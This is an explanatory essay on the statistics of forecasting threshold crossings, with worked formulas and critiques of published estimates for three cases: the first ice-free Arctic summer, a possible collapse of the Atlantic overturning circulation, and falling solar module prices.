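Alexandra Jahn of the University of Colorado Boulder and her colleagues asked how precise a forecast could be even if its climate model were perfect. For *How predictable is the timing of a summer ice-free Arctic?* (2016), they used a large ensemble, which is many runs of one model with the same drivers and slightly different starting states. The model was the Community Earth System Model (CESM), which simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice together. Jahn, in *Projections of 21st century Arctic sea ice loss*, describes how the ensemble works:

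1. One run simulates the climate from 1850 onwards.
2. The other runs branch off from it in 1920. Almost all of them start from the same state, except that the modellers change the air temperatures by around 0.00000000000001 °C, about the size of a computer's rounding errors.
3. Every run continues to 2100 with the same drivers, which follow the historical record up to 2005 and a high-emissions scenario after that.
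4. The researchers note the first year in each run when September ice extent falls below 1 million km².

The atmosphere is chaotic, so these tiny differences grow until each run has its own weather, warm and cold decades, and years of low ice. The average of all the runs shows the trend that the drivers produce, and the spread around it shows the variability. The real world corresponds to a single run, so there is no reason to expect it to follow the average.

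The earliest of the 40 runs became ice-free in 2032 and the latest in 2053. This 21-year range comes from variability alone. The dates cluster within it. When the ensemble had only 30 runs, Jahn, Holland and Kay (2014), in *Internal Variability Limits the Predictability of a Summer Ice-Free Arctic*, found the same range, with most runs becoming ice-free between 2040 and 2044.

The full range also depends on the number of runs, since a larger sample is more likely to include extreme dates. Five other models, with 5 to 10 runs each, had ranges of only 7 to 15 years. Jahn's team drew random subsets of similar size from the CESM runs and got similar ranges, so the narrower ranges don't show that the other models have less variability.

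The range spans two decades mostly because the trend is gradual. The 2024 review estimates that once the average ice area falls to about 2 million km², weather like that of the record-low years 2007 and 2012 could push the ice below the threshold. That average is still 1 million km² above the threshold, and at the mean rate of loss since 1979 it would take another 13 years to get there.

To see how much emissions matter, Jahn's team used 15 more runs with a medium-emissions scenario. These became ice-free between 2043 and 2058. Together with the high-emissions runs, they cover 2032 to 2058, so the choice of scenario adds about 5 years to the uncertainty. Emissions have a much larger effect on how soon every September becomes ice-free. *How predictable is the first ice-free Arctic summer?* (Jahn, 2016) reports that this happens by the late 2060s in the high-emissions runs, while only a few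 medium-emissions runs reach that state by 2080.

The researchers also tested whether the current state of the ice could show which run the real world resembles. They compared each run's crossing date with its ice extent, volume and thickness and with global temperature, but none of these narrowed the range of dates. Jahn's *Predictability of an ice-free Arctic using the CESM Large Ensemble* reports that even ice thickness in 2015 or 2020 did not distinguish the earliest run from the latest. Better measurements of today's ice would therefore not help predict a crossing in the 2030s or later. They may help once the crossing is close, but the 2024 review puts the limit of such forecasts at a few seasons to a few years ahead.

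### Dividing the uncertainty into shares

Variability accounts for two decades of uncertainty, but the crossing dates from different climate models are more than a century apart. Hawkins and Sutton developed a way to compare the sources of uncertainty, and Bonan, Lehner and Holland, in *Partitioning uncertainty in projections of Arctic sea ice*, applied it to large ensembles from six models. For a forecast of the ice at time t, the total variance is

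$$T(t) = I(t) + M(t) + S(t)$$

I is internal variability, the variance between runs of the same model, averaged over the six models. M is model uncertainty, the variance between the models' ensemble averages. S is scenario uncertainty, the variance between the average projections for different emissions scenarios. The share of each source is I/T, M/T or S/T.

Shares of variance are easy to misread because variances add but standard deviations do not. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 million km² between runs, 0.8 between models and 0.2 between scenarios. The variances are then 0.25, 0.64 and 0.04, so internal variability has a share of 27%. Without it, the total standard deviation would fall by only 15%, from 0.96 to 0.82.

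Bonan and colleagues found that internal variability initially accounts for about 30% of the total uncertainty in projections of September ice, and later for about 10%. Its share falls because the differences between models and between scenarios grow, not necessarily because the fluctuations get smaller. Model uncertainty reaches about 70% of the total by the middle of the century, then falls to about 20% by 2100, when scenario uncertainty dominates. This is probably because, if emissions are high, September ice is completely gone in most models by then.

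The initial 30% could be as low as 10–20% or as high as 50–60%, depending on which model is used to estimate variability. The published version of *Partitioning uncertainty in projections of Arctic sea ice*, which measures ice area instead of extent, gives a maximum of 40–60% for the next decade.

Each source's share of the uncertainty also depends on how much ice is left. Bonan and colleagues left out scenario uncertainty and compared runs with the same volume of ice instead of the same date. Internal variability accounted for about 10% of the remaining uncertainty at most volumes, but about 80% below 1,000 km³. It therefore replaces model uncertainty as the main source just before the crossing.

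### Time of emergence

Some thresholds depend on variability by definition. The time of emergence is the first year in which the signal of climate change, divided by the noise of natural variability, exceeds a chosen ratio, such as 1 or 2. Hawkins and Sutton estimated it for local air temperature. Their signal was the smoothed warming since 1986–2005, and their noise was the standard deviation from one year to the next in simulations of the pre-industrial climate. If the warming is steady, the time of emergence is

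$$T_E = \frac{kN}{r}$$

where k is the chosen ratio, N the noise and r the yearly warming. With noise of 0.5 °C and warming of 0.03 °C a year, a ratio of 2 takes 33 years. If the noise is 0.8 °C, it takes 53 years, and if the warming is also slower, at 0.02 °C a year, it takes 80.

The 15 climate models that Hawkins and Sutton used differed by up to a factor of three in noise, and by up to 4 °C in projected warming by 2040 at high latitudes. The time of emergence therefore varied between models by at least 30 years in the regions examined, and by as much as 60 years in some. Giving every model the same noise did not consistently narrow the range, because the warming rates still differed.

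Nearly all of the 30 to 60 years of uncertainty comes from differences between models, whereas the two decades in Jahn's ensemble come from variability. When Hawkins and Sutton ran a single model ten times, the standard deviation of its emergence dates was less than 3 years. They date when a smoothed signal crosses a threshold, so a single warm year cannot bring the date forward. Better models could therefore reduce the uncertainty in emergence dates, but not the uncertainty that variability causes in the date of the first ice-free year.

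### The pause since 2005

After the record lows of 2007 and 2012, some researchers predicted an ice-free summer before 2020, but the loss slowed. *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) reports that September ice extent fell by 0.29 or 0.35 million km² per decade between 2005 and 2024, depending on the dataset. Neither trend is statistically distinguishable from zero, and both are four to five times slower than the loss between 1993 and 2012. The slowdown appears in every month of the year and in estimates of ice volume.

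Greenhouse gases kept rising throughout this period, so England and colleagues checked whether climate models ever produce such a pause under the same conditions. In every available large ensemble with at least 10 runs, they counted the runs that lost ice more slowly than 0.29 million km² per decade over the same 20 years. On average, nearly 20% did. The share ranged from 0% to about 40% across models, and the two models with no such runs both warm very strongly in response to greenhouse gases.

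This probably understates how often we should expect a pause. England and colleagues chose the years 2005–2024 after seeing the slow ice loss, much as a change-point test uses the data to set its date. A pause is more likely to occur somewhere in a long record than in those particular years.

In nearly half of the same runs that had a pause, it continued for another 5 years, and in about a quarter it continued for another 10, although the models differed widely. In 2025 the runs with a pause averaged 0.6 million km² more ice than those without, and most of this difference disappeared within a decade. The present state of the ice therefore helps predict the next few years, which is compatible with Jahn's finding that it is of little help in predicting the more distant crossing date. Ice loss is faster than the long-term trend while the extra ice disappears.

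A one-in-five chance is no reason to reject the models, but it doesn't prove that variability caused the pause. England and colleagues also looked at the ensemble averages, which show the effect of the drivers alone. In over 85% of the models, the average loss was faster than the observed loss, so if those models are right, variability must have slowed the real loss. England told Mongabay that he suspects the oceans caused the slowdown, because atmospheric influences usually affect only some months (*No new record low for Arctic sea ice loss in 2025*, 2025).

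But all the models could lack the same driver. The standard scenarios leave out the recent increase in northern forest fires, whose smoke can reflect sunlight. When researchers added the fires to CESM, its September ice recovered quickly, but similar experiments with another model seemed to show the opposite. The fires may therefore be a hidden driver of the pause, and counting runs cannot rule this out because all those runs omit the increase.

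Record-low winter ice extents in 2025 and 2026 made the 20-year winter decline statistically significant again (Chan, 2026, *Record low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea ice decline*). Simon Josey, a co-author of the paper, expects winter ice to fluctuate around this lower level for the next few years (University of Southampton, 2026, *Arctic winter sea ice returns to significant decline*). This is modest evidence that the pause is ending, but the threshold concerns September ice, which did not reach a record low in 2025.

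### When the first ice-free summer may come

The 2024 review concludes that the first ice-free September could come in the 2020s or 2030s and is likely by 2050. It finds that emissions have no effect on this first date, though the older CESM runs showed a small one. Models that reproduce the observed ice reasonably well give a range of 2015 to 2052 for high emissions. The first decade of that range has passed without an ice-free September.

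Other researchers correct the models instead of selecting among them. Models that start with too much ice tend to lose it too late, and Bonan attributes most of the spread between models to errors in their present ice area. After correction, the chance of an ice-free September reaches 50% between 2037 and 2044 under high emissions. For medium emissions, the UW Program on Climate Change's *Explaining the spread in projections of Arctic sea ice* gives 2042 to 2062, about 15 years earlier than the uncorrected models project.

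Another approach is to date the crossing by global temperature, so that the forecast depends much less on emissions. According to the review, a first ice-free September is likely by the time long-term warming reaches 1.8 °C. If warming passes 1.5 °C in 2028, it will reach 1.8 °C in 2036 at Foster and Rahmstorf's rate of 0.36 °C per decade, or in 2043 at the older rate of 0.2 °C. The pause is a reason to lean towards the later dates. England and colleagues note that if it lasts another 5 to 10 years, an early ice-free summer becomes less likely than in the raw model results.

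All these dates depend on how the crossing is defined. Most projections use the September average, but in a newer CESM ensemble the first single ice-free day came an average of 4 years before the first ice-free September average, and up to 18 years before it in some runs. The same model also crosses the threshold an average of 8 years earlier when ice is measured by area instead of extent, because area counts only the ice itself, while extent counts the whole of any grid cell with at least 15% ice.

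One ice-free September also doesn't mean that the next will be ice-free. At 1.5 °C of warming, a second would probably not follow for several decades, whereas at 2 °C there would be one every two or three years. The review therefore also gives dates for consistently ice-free conditions, which begin between 2035 and 2067 in models that researchers have selected or corrected. They follow the first ice-free September by only a few years under very high emissions, but by about 15 years under low emissions, because slower ice loss means a longer period in which a single bad year could leave September ice-free.

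### What a large ensemble cannot measure

A large ensemble measures the variability of its model, which may differ from that of the real Arctic. The review notes that some models give a range of more than 20 years for the first ice-free September. The CESM runs also all start from essentially the same ocean state, and their designers warn that the ensemble does not include the variability that comes from different ocean states. England considers the oceans the most likely cause of the pause.

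Checking a model's variability against observations raises the same problem of separating the trend from the fluctuations in a single record. Hawkins and Sutton found that temperatures in models fluctuate up to 20% too much over the northern middle and high latitudes, but they first had to estimate and remove the observed trend.

The method also requires a model of the whole system that researchers can run many times. AI developers can repeat a small training run with different random seeds, but nobody has a comparable simulation of the AI industry, including its budgets, discoveries and release decisions. Forecasters of AI capability therefore have to estimate variability from the one history that happened.

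## When the Atlantic overturning circulation might collapse

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) may have a threshold, but nobody knows where it lies. Researchers therefore can't measure how far away it is, as they can with the stated threshold for an ice-free Arctic. In the AMOC, warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools, sinks in the far north and returns south at depth. The flow is about 17 sverdrups (Sv), or 17 million cubic metres of water a second, and it carries a lot of heat north across the equator. According to *Atlantic overturning*, a change in the AMOC would affect sea level, monsoons and Europe's climate, among other things.

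Instruments have monitored the AMOC continuously only since 2004. According to *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (2026), these observations cannot yet confirm or refute a weakening. Two Danish researchers nevertheless estimated when the AMOC would collapse, mainly from changes in the size and persistence of temperature fluctuations.

### How the circulation can tip

The AMOC partly sustains itself by carrying salt north, where the salt helps make the water dense enough to sink. Rain and melting ice dilute the salt. If this weakens the flow, less salt arrives, and the flow weakens further. A tipping point is the level of a driver at which restoring forces can no longer maintain a state, and the state disappears.

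The simplest equation with this behaviour is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -A(x-m)^2 - \lambda$$

Here x is the strength of the circulation, A and m are constants, and λ is the driver, which starts below zero and slowly rises. While λ is negative, x has two resting points, √(|λ|/A) above and below m. The upper one is stable, so x returns to it after a small disturbance. If a disturbance pushes x below the lower one, x keeps falling. As λ rises, the two points move towards each other, and at λ = 0 they merge and vanish.

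Because of the square root, the average gives little warning. When the driver has covered half the distance to the tipping point, the stable state has lost only 29% of its height above m. After 90% of the distance it has lost 68%, and it loses the remaining 32% in the last tenth. Extending the early decline in a straight line would therefore give a collapse date that is much too late.

### Critical slowing down

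The fluctuations around the stable state can give an earlier sign. For small fluctuations, a linear model is enough:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

In this model x is the distance from the stable state, ε is a random push with variance σ², and a is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one step later. After five steps, 3% of a disturbance is left if a is 0.5, and 59% if a is 0.9. As a system approaches a tipping point, the restoring forces weaken and a rises towards 1.

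This has two measurable effects. Neighbouring readings become more alike, since their correlation, called the autocorrelation, equals a. The variance also rises, because old disturbances have not faded when new ones arrive. In a steady state the variance V satisfies V = a²V + σ², which gives

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

The variance is 1.33σ² when a = 0.5 and 5.26σ² when a = 0.9, almost four times as large, even though the pushes are the same size. Scientists call the slower recovery critical slowing down. Ecologists look for it as an early sign that an ecosystem may collapse, much as AI researchers look inside a network for early signs of a new ability.

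Both effects can also have other causes. Stronger pushes raise the variance, and longer-lasting pushes raise the autocorrelation, even if the system is no less stable. Detecting the effects also takes a long record. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports up to 250 years' warning in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

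### From sea temperatures to a date

No direct record of the AMOC is nearly that long, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used a proxy for its strength. They took the monthly sea surface temperature from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a region of the northern North Atlantic, because a weaker AMOC should bring less heat there. To remove global warming from the record, they subtracted twice the global average sea surface temperature. They chose the factor of two because it gave the best match to a separate estimate of the AMOC for 1957 to 2004.

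Variance and autocorrelation, calculated in 50-year windows, have both exceeded the range expected of a stable system since about 1970. To get from this to a date, the Ditlevsens assumed that the AMOC follows the tipping equation above, with random noise added. In that equation the rate of recovery is 2√(A|λ|), so its square is proportional to the distance left to the tipping point. They then proceeded as follows:

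1. Estimate the noise σ² and the variance γ² in each window.
2. Calculate the remaining distance, A|λ| = (σ²/4γ²)².
3. Fit a line to these distances that is flat until some starting year and then falls steadily.
4. Extend the line to zero.

In the best fit, the driver began to move in 1924 and reaches the tipping point 133 years later, in 2057. By 2020 it had covered 72% of the distance, which should have almost doubled the variance.

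They also used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed monthly readings most probable. This method needs no windows and uses the data more efficiently, but it relies more heavily on the equation. It also gave 2057, with a 95% interval of 2025 to 2095. The University of Copenhagen (2023) announced that the AMOC would collapse in that period "with 95 percent certainty".

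The interval does not justify that certainty. The Ditlevsens calculated it by simulating 1,000 records from their fitted equation and re-estimating the date from each. The spread of those estimates measures how much chance fluctuations could move the date if the equation is right. It does not include the possibility that the equation is wrong, and the Ditlevsens acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work.

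The published figures have also changed. After a reader, Anders Gantzhorn Kristensen, found an error in the code for the second method, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025) moved that method's estimate by eight years in *Author Correction*. Their April 2023 preprint had yet another interval.

| Version | Global average subtracted | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, April 2023 | Twice | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
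| Original article, July 2023 | Twice | 2057 | 2025–2095 |
| Corrected article, August 2025 | Twice | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Corrected article, August 2025 | Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Corrected article, August 2025 | Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

The coding error affects the estimated collapse date much less than the adjustment for global warming does. Earlier researchers subtracted the global average once, which moves the estimate from 2065 to 2123. The preference for 2065 rests on a comparison with less than 50 years of AMOC estimates.

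The driver in this forecast is hidden. Fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic is the usual candidate, but its sources are poorly measured, so the Ditlevsens did not specify the driver. They assumed that it was constant until 1924, has moved towards the tipping point at a steady rate since then, and will continue to do so. They support this assumption by pointing out that carbon dioxide's warming effect depends on the logarithm of its concentration, which has risen almost linearly.

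### Objections to the model

*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on artificial records for which the right answer was known. Some came from a linear system that cannot tip, with a downward trend and noise that became more persistent over time. The maximum-likelihood method gave a collapse date for every one of these records, and extrapolating the autocorrelation gave a date for about three quarters of them. A third method, which allows for changing noise, gave a date for about half, because when the true slope is zero, the estimated slope is positive half the time. A date from any of these methods is therefore no evidence that a collapse is coming.

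The equation can give the wrong date even for systems that can tip. Many different systems follow it when they are very close to a tipping point, but the Ditlevsens apply it to the whole century leading up to one. When Ben-Yami and colleagues generated records from a slightly more complex model of the AMOC, with two variables instead of one, the simple equation gave tipping dates that were considerably too early. It still fitted those records about as well as it fits the real one, so the good fit that the Ditlevsens cited as support doesn't show that their equation is right.

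Another problem is that fluctuations in the fitted equation fade within about four months, whereas the AMOC in climate models varies most strongly over 5 to 100 years. A slow natural swing can therefore look like an approach to collapse. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse in a full climate model and found that statistical warning signals depended on which stretch of the simulation they analysed. Ben-Yami's team reported that most 150-year stretches, about the length of the real record, did not yield an accurate date for the collapse.

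The driver probably hasn't changed linearly either. Aerosol pollution probably slowed the weakening of the AMOC in past decades, and meltwater from Greenland has increased nonlinearly. The logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration would keep rising linearly only under SSP5-8.5, a scenario of rapidly growing fossil fuel use.

### Objections to the temperature record

The temperature of the subpolar gyre depends on the atmosphere as well as on the AMOC, and its correlation with the AMOC changes over time. The gyre may even have a tipping point of its own. If so, a real loss of stability in the record could be a warning about the gyre rather than the whole circulation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper warning of a collapse*, Andrew Watson of the University of Exeter similarly suggested that the instability might mean only a change in where the water sinks.

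A proxy can follow a system's average quite well and still be useless for predicting when the system will collapse. *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (2025) gives an example with two variables, x and y. Their sum gives an accurate date once the system is close to tipping, but their difference gives no prediction before noise tips the system. Where a proxy is measured also matters. In *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024), salinity along a line across the South Atlantic gave about the right date for a simulated collapse, while salinity along two lines farther north gave inconsistent dates.

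A further problem is that ocean measurements were sparse and uneven until at least the middle of the twentieth century, so researchers have to fill the gaps. HadISST, the dataset the Ditlevsens used, fills them with values that tend towards the normal temperature wherever there is little information. This damps the early fluctuations, so the variance rises as coverage improves, even if the ocean has not changed. The effect on the date can be large, because the estimated distance to collapse depends on the inverse square of the variance. If better coverage alone doubled the variance, the first method would put the AMOC three quarters of the way to collapse.

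Ben-Yami and colleagues compared several datasets and found that the variance rose over the whole period only in HadISST. They then applied the maximum-likelihood method to the alternatives. With the Ditlevsens' own version of the proxy, the predicted collapse came this century in HadISST and after the year 3000 in another dataset, ERSSTv5. With other proxies, the dates from ERSSTv5 extended beyond 4700. A third dataset, HadCRUT5, comes in 200 versions that represent its measurement uncertainty. Its dates were spread over several thousand years, and for some proxies almost a quarter of the versions gave no collapse. The method cannot support a forecast of either 4700 or 2065, because its dates vary so widely between reasonable choices of data.

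### Declining stability without a date

Ben-Yami's team still considers critical slowing down useful. The autocorrelation and the rate of recovery are much less sensitive to these problems than the variance, and researchers can check whether their trends persist across several proxies and datasets. In an earlier study, Ben-Yami and others made this check for the AMOC, and the loss of stability remained significant. With the same data uncertainty, however, the estimated collapse date ranges from 2050 to never. Ben-Yami and colleagues conclude that such signals can show that the AMOC is less stable than it was, but not when, or whether, it will tip. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion stated in its title.

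More recent work also gives reasons for caution about this conclusion. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions*, notes that autocorrelation and variance fell, instead of rising, before a well-studied simulated collapse. Systems can also tip because the driver changes too fast for them to adjust, rather than because it passes a fixed level. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) tested the standard signals on this kind of collapse in a simple AMOC model, and they tended to raise false alarms in runs that did not tip. Critical slowing down in the record is thus some evidence of declining stability, but it is not conclusive, and its absence does not rule out a collapse.

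### Estimates from climate models

How fast the driver changes may matter a great deal for the real AMOC. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide at three rates in the Community Earth System Model. At 2.5 and 5 parts per million a year, the AMOC began to collapse at about 2 °C of warming. At 0.5 parts per million a year, it was still stable at 5.5 °C. Atmospheric carbon dioxide is currently rising by 2.6 parts per million a year.

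Surface water can still sink under slow warming because the deep ocean and the surface become lighter at similar rates. If warming is fast, the surface becomes lighter first and the sinking stops. If the real ocean behaves like this, the AMOC has no single temperature threshold and, unlike with Arctic ice, forecasters cannot convert a warming projection into a collapse date.

Under standard emissions scenarios, the AMOC in the same model starts to collapse in about 2060 with high emissions and 2110 with medium emissions, and it recovers with low emissions. The 2060 date is close to the Ditlevsens' 2065, but the agreement only weakly supports either estimate. The model's AMOC is probably too stable, so the researchers added 0.45 Sv of fresh water to correct for this, which is close to the 0.5 Sv at which it collapses without any warming. When they added only 0.18 Sv, the AMOC recovered under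 medium emissions.

Other models give less alarming results. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, ran 34 climate models with extreme greenhouse warming or extreme amounts of fresh water. The AMOC weakened but did not stop completely in any model, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. In a correction, they specify that they consider it unlikely that the AMOC will collapse this century, meaning that its flow falls below 6 Sv. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that none of the CMIP6 models in the IPCC's latest assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, although the IPCC was less confident in this finding than in earlier reports. These results are less reassuring if climate models share a bias towards stability, as both the Ditlevsens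 and van Westen's team believe.

Whether the AMOC counts as collapsed also depends on the crossing rule. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated warming of up to 10 °C in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*. The flow fell below the levels that researchers use to define a collapse, but it declined almost in proportion to temperature and recovered promptly when the climate cooled. The simulated AMOC therefore collapsed under a rule based on the strength of the flow, but not under one based on tipping.

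Physical warning signs may be more useful than variance and autocorrelation, because they depend on how the circulation works. One is the amount of fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, which reached a minimum before the collapse that van Westen and colleagues simulated in 2024. Estimates that combine observations with a model suggest that the real AMOC is moving towards such a collapse. Another is the path of the Gulf Stream. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a detailed ocean simulation in which the path jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward shift since 1993 but no such jump. A few decades of warning would be valuable, but a single simulation gives little idea of how long the real delay would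 be.

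## When solar modules fall below a given price

Solar modules cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Larger factories, cheaper materials, research and government policy all contributed, but nobody has a complete record of these drivers. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) therefore modelled only the average rate at which a technology gets cheaper and the shocks around that rate. They used the history of dozens of technologies to measure how wrong forecasts made this way usually are.

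### Shocks that last

The model describes the natural logarithm of cost, because a given percentage change is then always the same distance. If y is the log cost, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here μ is the drift, the average change per year, and n is a random shock with variance σ². A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. This model is called a random walk with drift, because each year's cost starts from wherever the earlier shocks left it.

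Shocks in a random walk are permanent. If a shock raises the log cost by 0.15, every later log cost is also 0.15 higher than it would have been, and with a drift of −0.10 per year, the technology reaches any lower price 1.5 years later. El Niño, by contrast, raises global temperature temporarily but does not change when the trend crosses 1.5 °C. A forecaster who thinks shocks are permanent should therefore start from the latest cost, not from a line fitted through the whole record.

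Permanent shocks also make the drift harder to estimate. The average yearly change is the last log cost minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the readings in between don't affect it. Its standard error is σ/√m for m yearly changes, so quadrupling the length of the record only halves the error. If the fluctuations were temporary and independent, quadrupling the length would cut the error to about an eighth.

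Real technologies probably have both permanent and temporary cost shocks. A better manufacturing process should lower costs for good, and a shortage of materials should raise them for a time. Most cost records are too short for the standard test of whether shocks are permanent. Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk mainly because it forecast better on average than a fitted line, especially over short periods.

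### How the error grows

To forecast the log cost τ years ahead, take its latest value and add τ times the estimated drift, μ̂. The error of this forecast is

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu-\hat{\mu}) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

The sum contains the τ shocks that have yet to happen. They are independent and each has variance σ², so together they have variance τσ². The estimated drift is an average of m past changes, which gives it a variance of σ²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies that variance by τ². Future shocks are independent of past ones, so the two variances add:

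$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

With ten past changes and a forecast five years ahead, the variance is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5 times σ², and a third of it comes from error in the drift. With five past changes and a forecast ten years ahead, it is 10 + 100/5 = 30 times σ², and error in the drift accounts for two thirds. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past yearly changes, the drift's share is τ/(τ + m). This share reaches half when the forecast covers as many years as the record. Records of AI progress are short, so even fairly short forecasts reach that point.

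Dividing these errors by the slope converts them to years. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a σ of 0.15 and a drift of −0.10. The standard deviation of the date is then roughly 4 years in the first case and 8 in the second.

Faster progress narrows this range only a little, because technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. A line fitted across the technologies in the study gives a typical shock of about 0.10 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year, which equals about a year of progress. For a technology whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year, the typical shock is about 0.40, or about ten months of progress.

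### Testing the formula on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. At each possible starting date, they estimated the drift and σ from the latest six years of prices, which give five yearly changes. They then forecast the price in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. They divided each error by the technology's estimated σ to pool errors across products as different as transistors and beer.

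The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. Estimating σ from only five changes adds to the error, but the prediction already allowed for that. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to correlated shocks and replaced n with

$$n_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

where v is a new, independent shock each year. If θ is 0.63, 63% of each new shock arrives again the year after. For long forecasts this multiplies the variance by about 1.9.

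They chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones, so the match in overall size is not independent confirmation. But the same value also fitted the errors across nearly the whole range from 1 to 20 years, which a single adjustable number would not necessarily do. Direct estimates of θ from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, which is more worrying. These estimates are poor because the records are short, but 0.63 may also be compensating for something the model leaves out, such as changes in drift over time.

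One result suggests that the drifts are fairly stable. When Farmer and Lafond used up to 16 past changes instead of five, the errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts. If the rates of progress had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Some technologies in the study did have clear change points, but these were too rare or too small to make the forecasts useless.

The choice of technologies makes the test easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. The results held when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, but that check cannot reveal a bias that affects all of them. Even for the technologies they kept, forecasts more than 11 years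 ahead tended to predict faster progress than occurred.

### The solar forecast and prices since

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes up to 2013 to forecast that solar modules would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Without their correction for correlated shocks, the estimate would be about 1%.

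They also calculated when solar modules would undercut an imaginary competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and never got cheaper, which is the same as forecasting when modules fall below 27 cents a watt. The log price has to fall by ln 3, or 1.10, which takes 11 years at 0.10 a year, so the chance of being below the threshold reaches 50% in about 2024. The standard deviation of the forecast log price for that year is 0.77, equivalent to nearly eight years of progress. The chance that the price has been below 27 cents at least once by 2024 is higher than 50%, because it could fall below the threshold and then rise again.

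For 2025, their formula gives a median of 25 cents, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from 5 cents to 1.23 dollars. The accuracy of this forecast depends on which price source is used. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives European prices of 27 cents for bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides, and 15 cents for "high efficiency" modules. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* gives an average spot price of 9 cents for silicon modules. All three prices would be lower in 2013 dollars.

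The median forecast was about right for the bifacial price but ten years late for the spot price, since it does not reach 9 cents until 2035. The formula gave about an 11% chance, or somewhat less after inflation, of a price of 9 cents or less in 2025. The sources even disagree about whether prices rose or fell that year. TaiyangNews reports a 9% rise after a sharp fall in 2024, whereas Dardour and colleagues report record lows in Europe. A threshold forecast for solar therefore has to name the product and the market as well as the price. Long price series can hide this problem. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), for example, joins three sources and uses European prices only from 2010 onwards.

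All of these prices are consistent with the forecast, but its range spans a factor of 25, so this is a weak test. The thousands of hindcasts are much better evidence for the method than its success with one technology.

Some of the recent fall may also be temporary. Farmer and Lafond's model is about costs, but for solar they had to use prices. Dardour and colleagues report that overcapacity led Chinese manufacturers to sell modules close to or below cost. By January 2026, the export price of the most common type of Chinese module had risen to 11.5 cents, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). It must have been below 9 cents a month earlier, so it had fallen below a threshold of 10 cents and then risen back above it. A lasting-average rule would not count this dip as a crossing.

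A 30% price rise undoes 2.6 years of progress at the old rate. If the rise is permanent, modules will reach every lower price 2.6 years later, and if it fades, the dates do not change. One cause is that China removed a 9% tax refund on exported modules in April 2026, which should raise export prices for as long as the policy lasts. Another is that silver became more expensive, but its price may fall again. By the end of September, export prices had recovered from their August lows but were still below their early July level, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026).

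### Time or production

A forecast based on time alone assumes that costs will keep falling whatever manufacturers do. The main alternative is Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aeroplane production. It holds that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. For solar modules the fall is around 20% per doubling, according to Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%*. In symbols,

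$$y = y_0 + \omega x$$

where x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω shows how strongly cost responds to it.

If cumulative production grows exponentially, x rises by the same amount r every year, and the log cost changes by ωr every year. Wright's law then produces the same curve as a time trend with drift μ = ωr. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated ω, r and μ separately for solar. Their estimates of −0.380 for ω and 0.318 for r imply a change in log cost of −0.121 a year. Their estimate of μ, from prices alone, was also −0.121.

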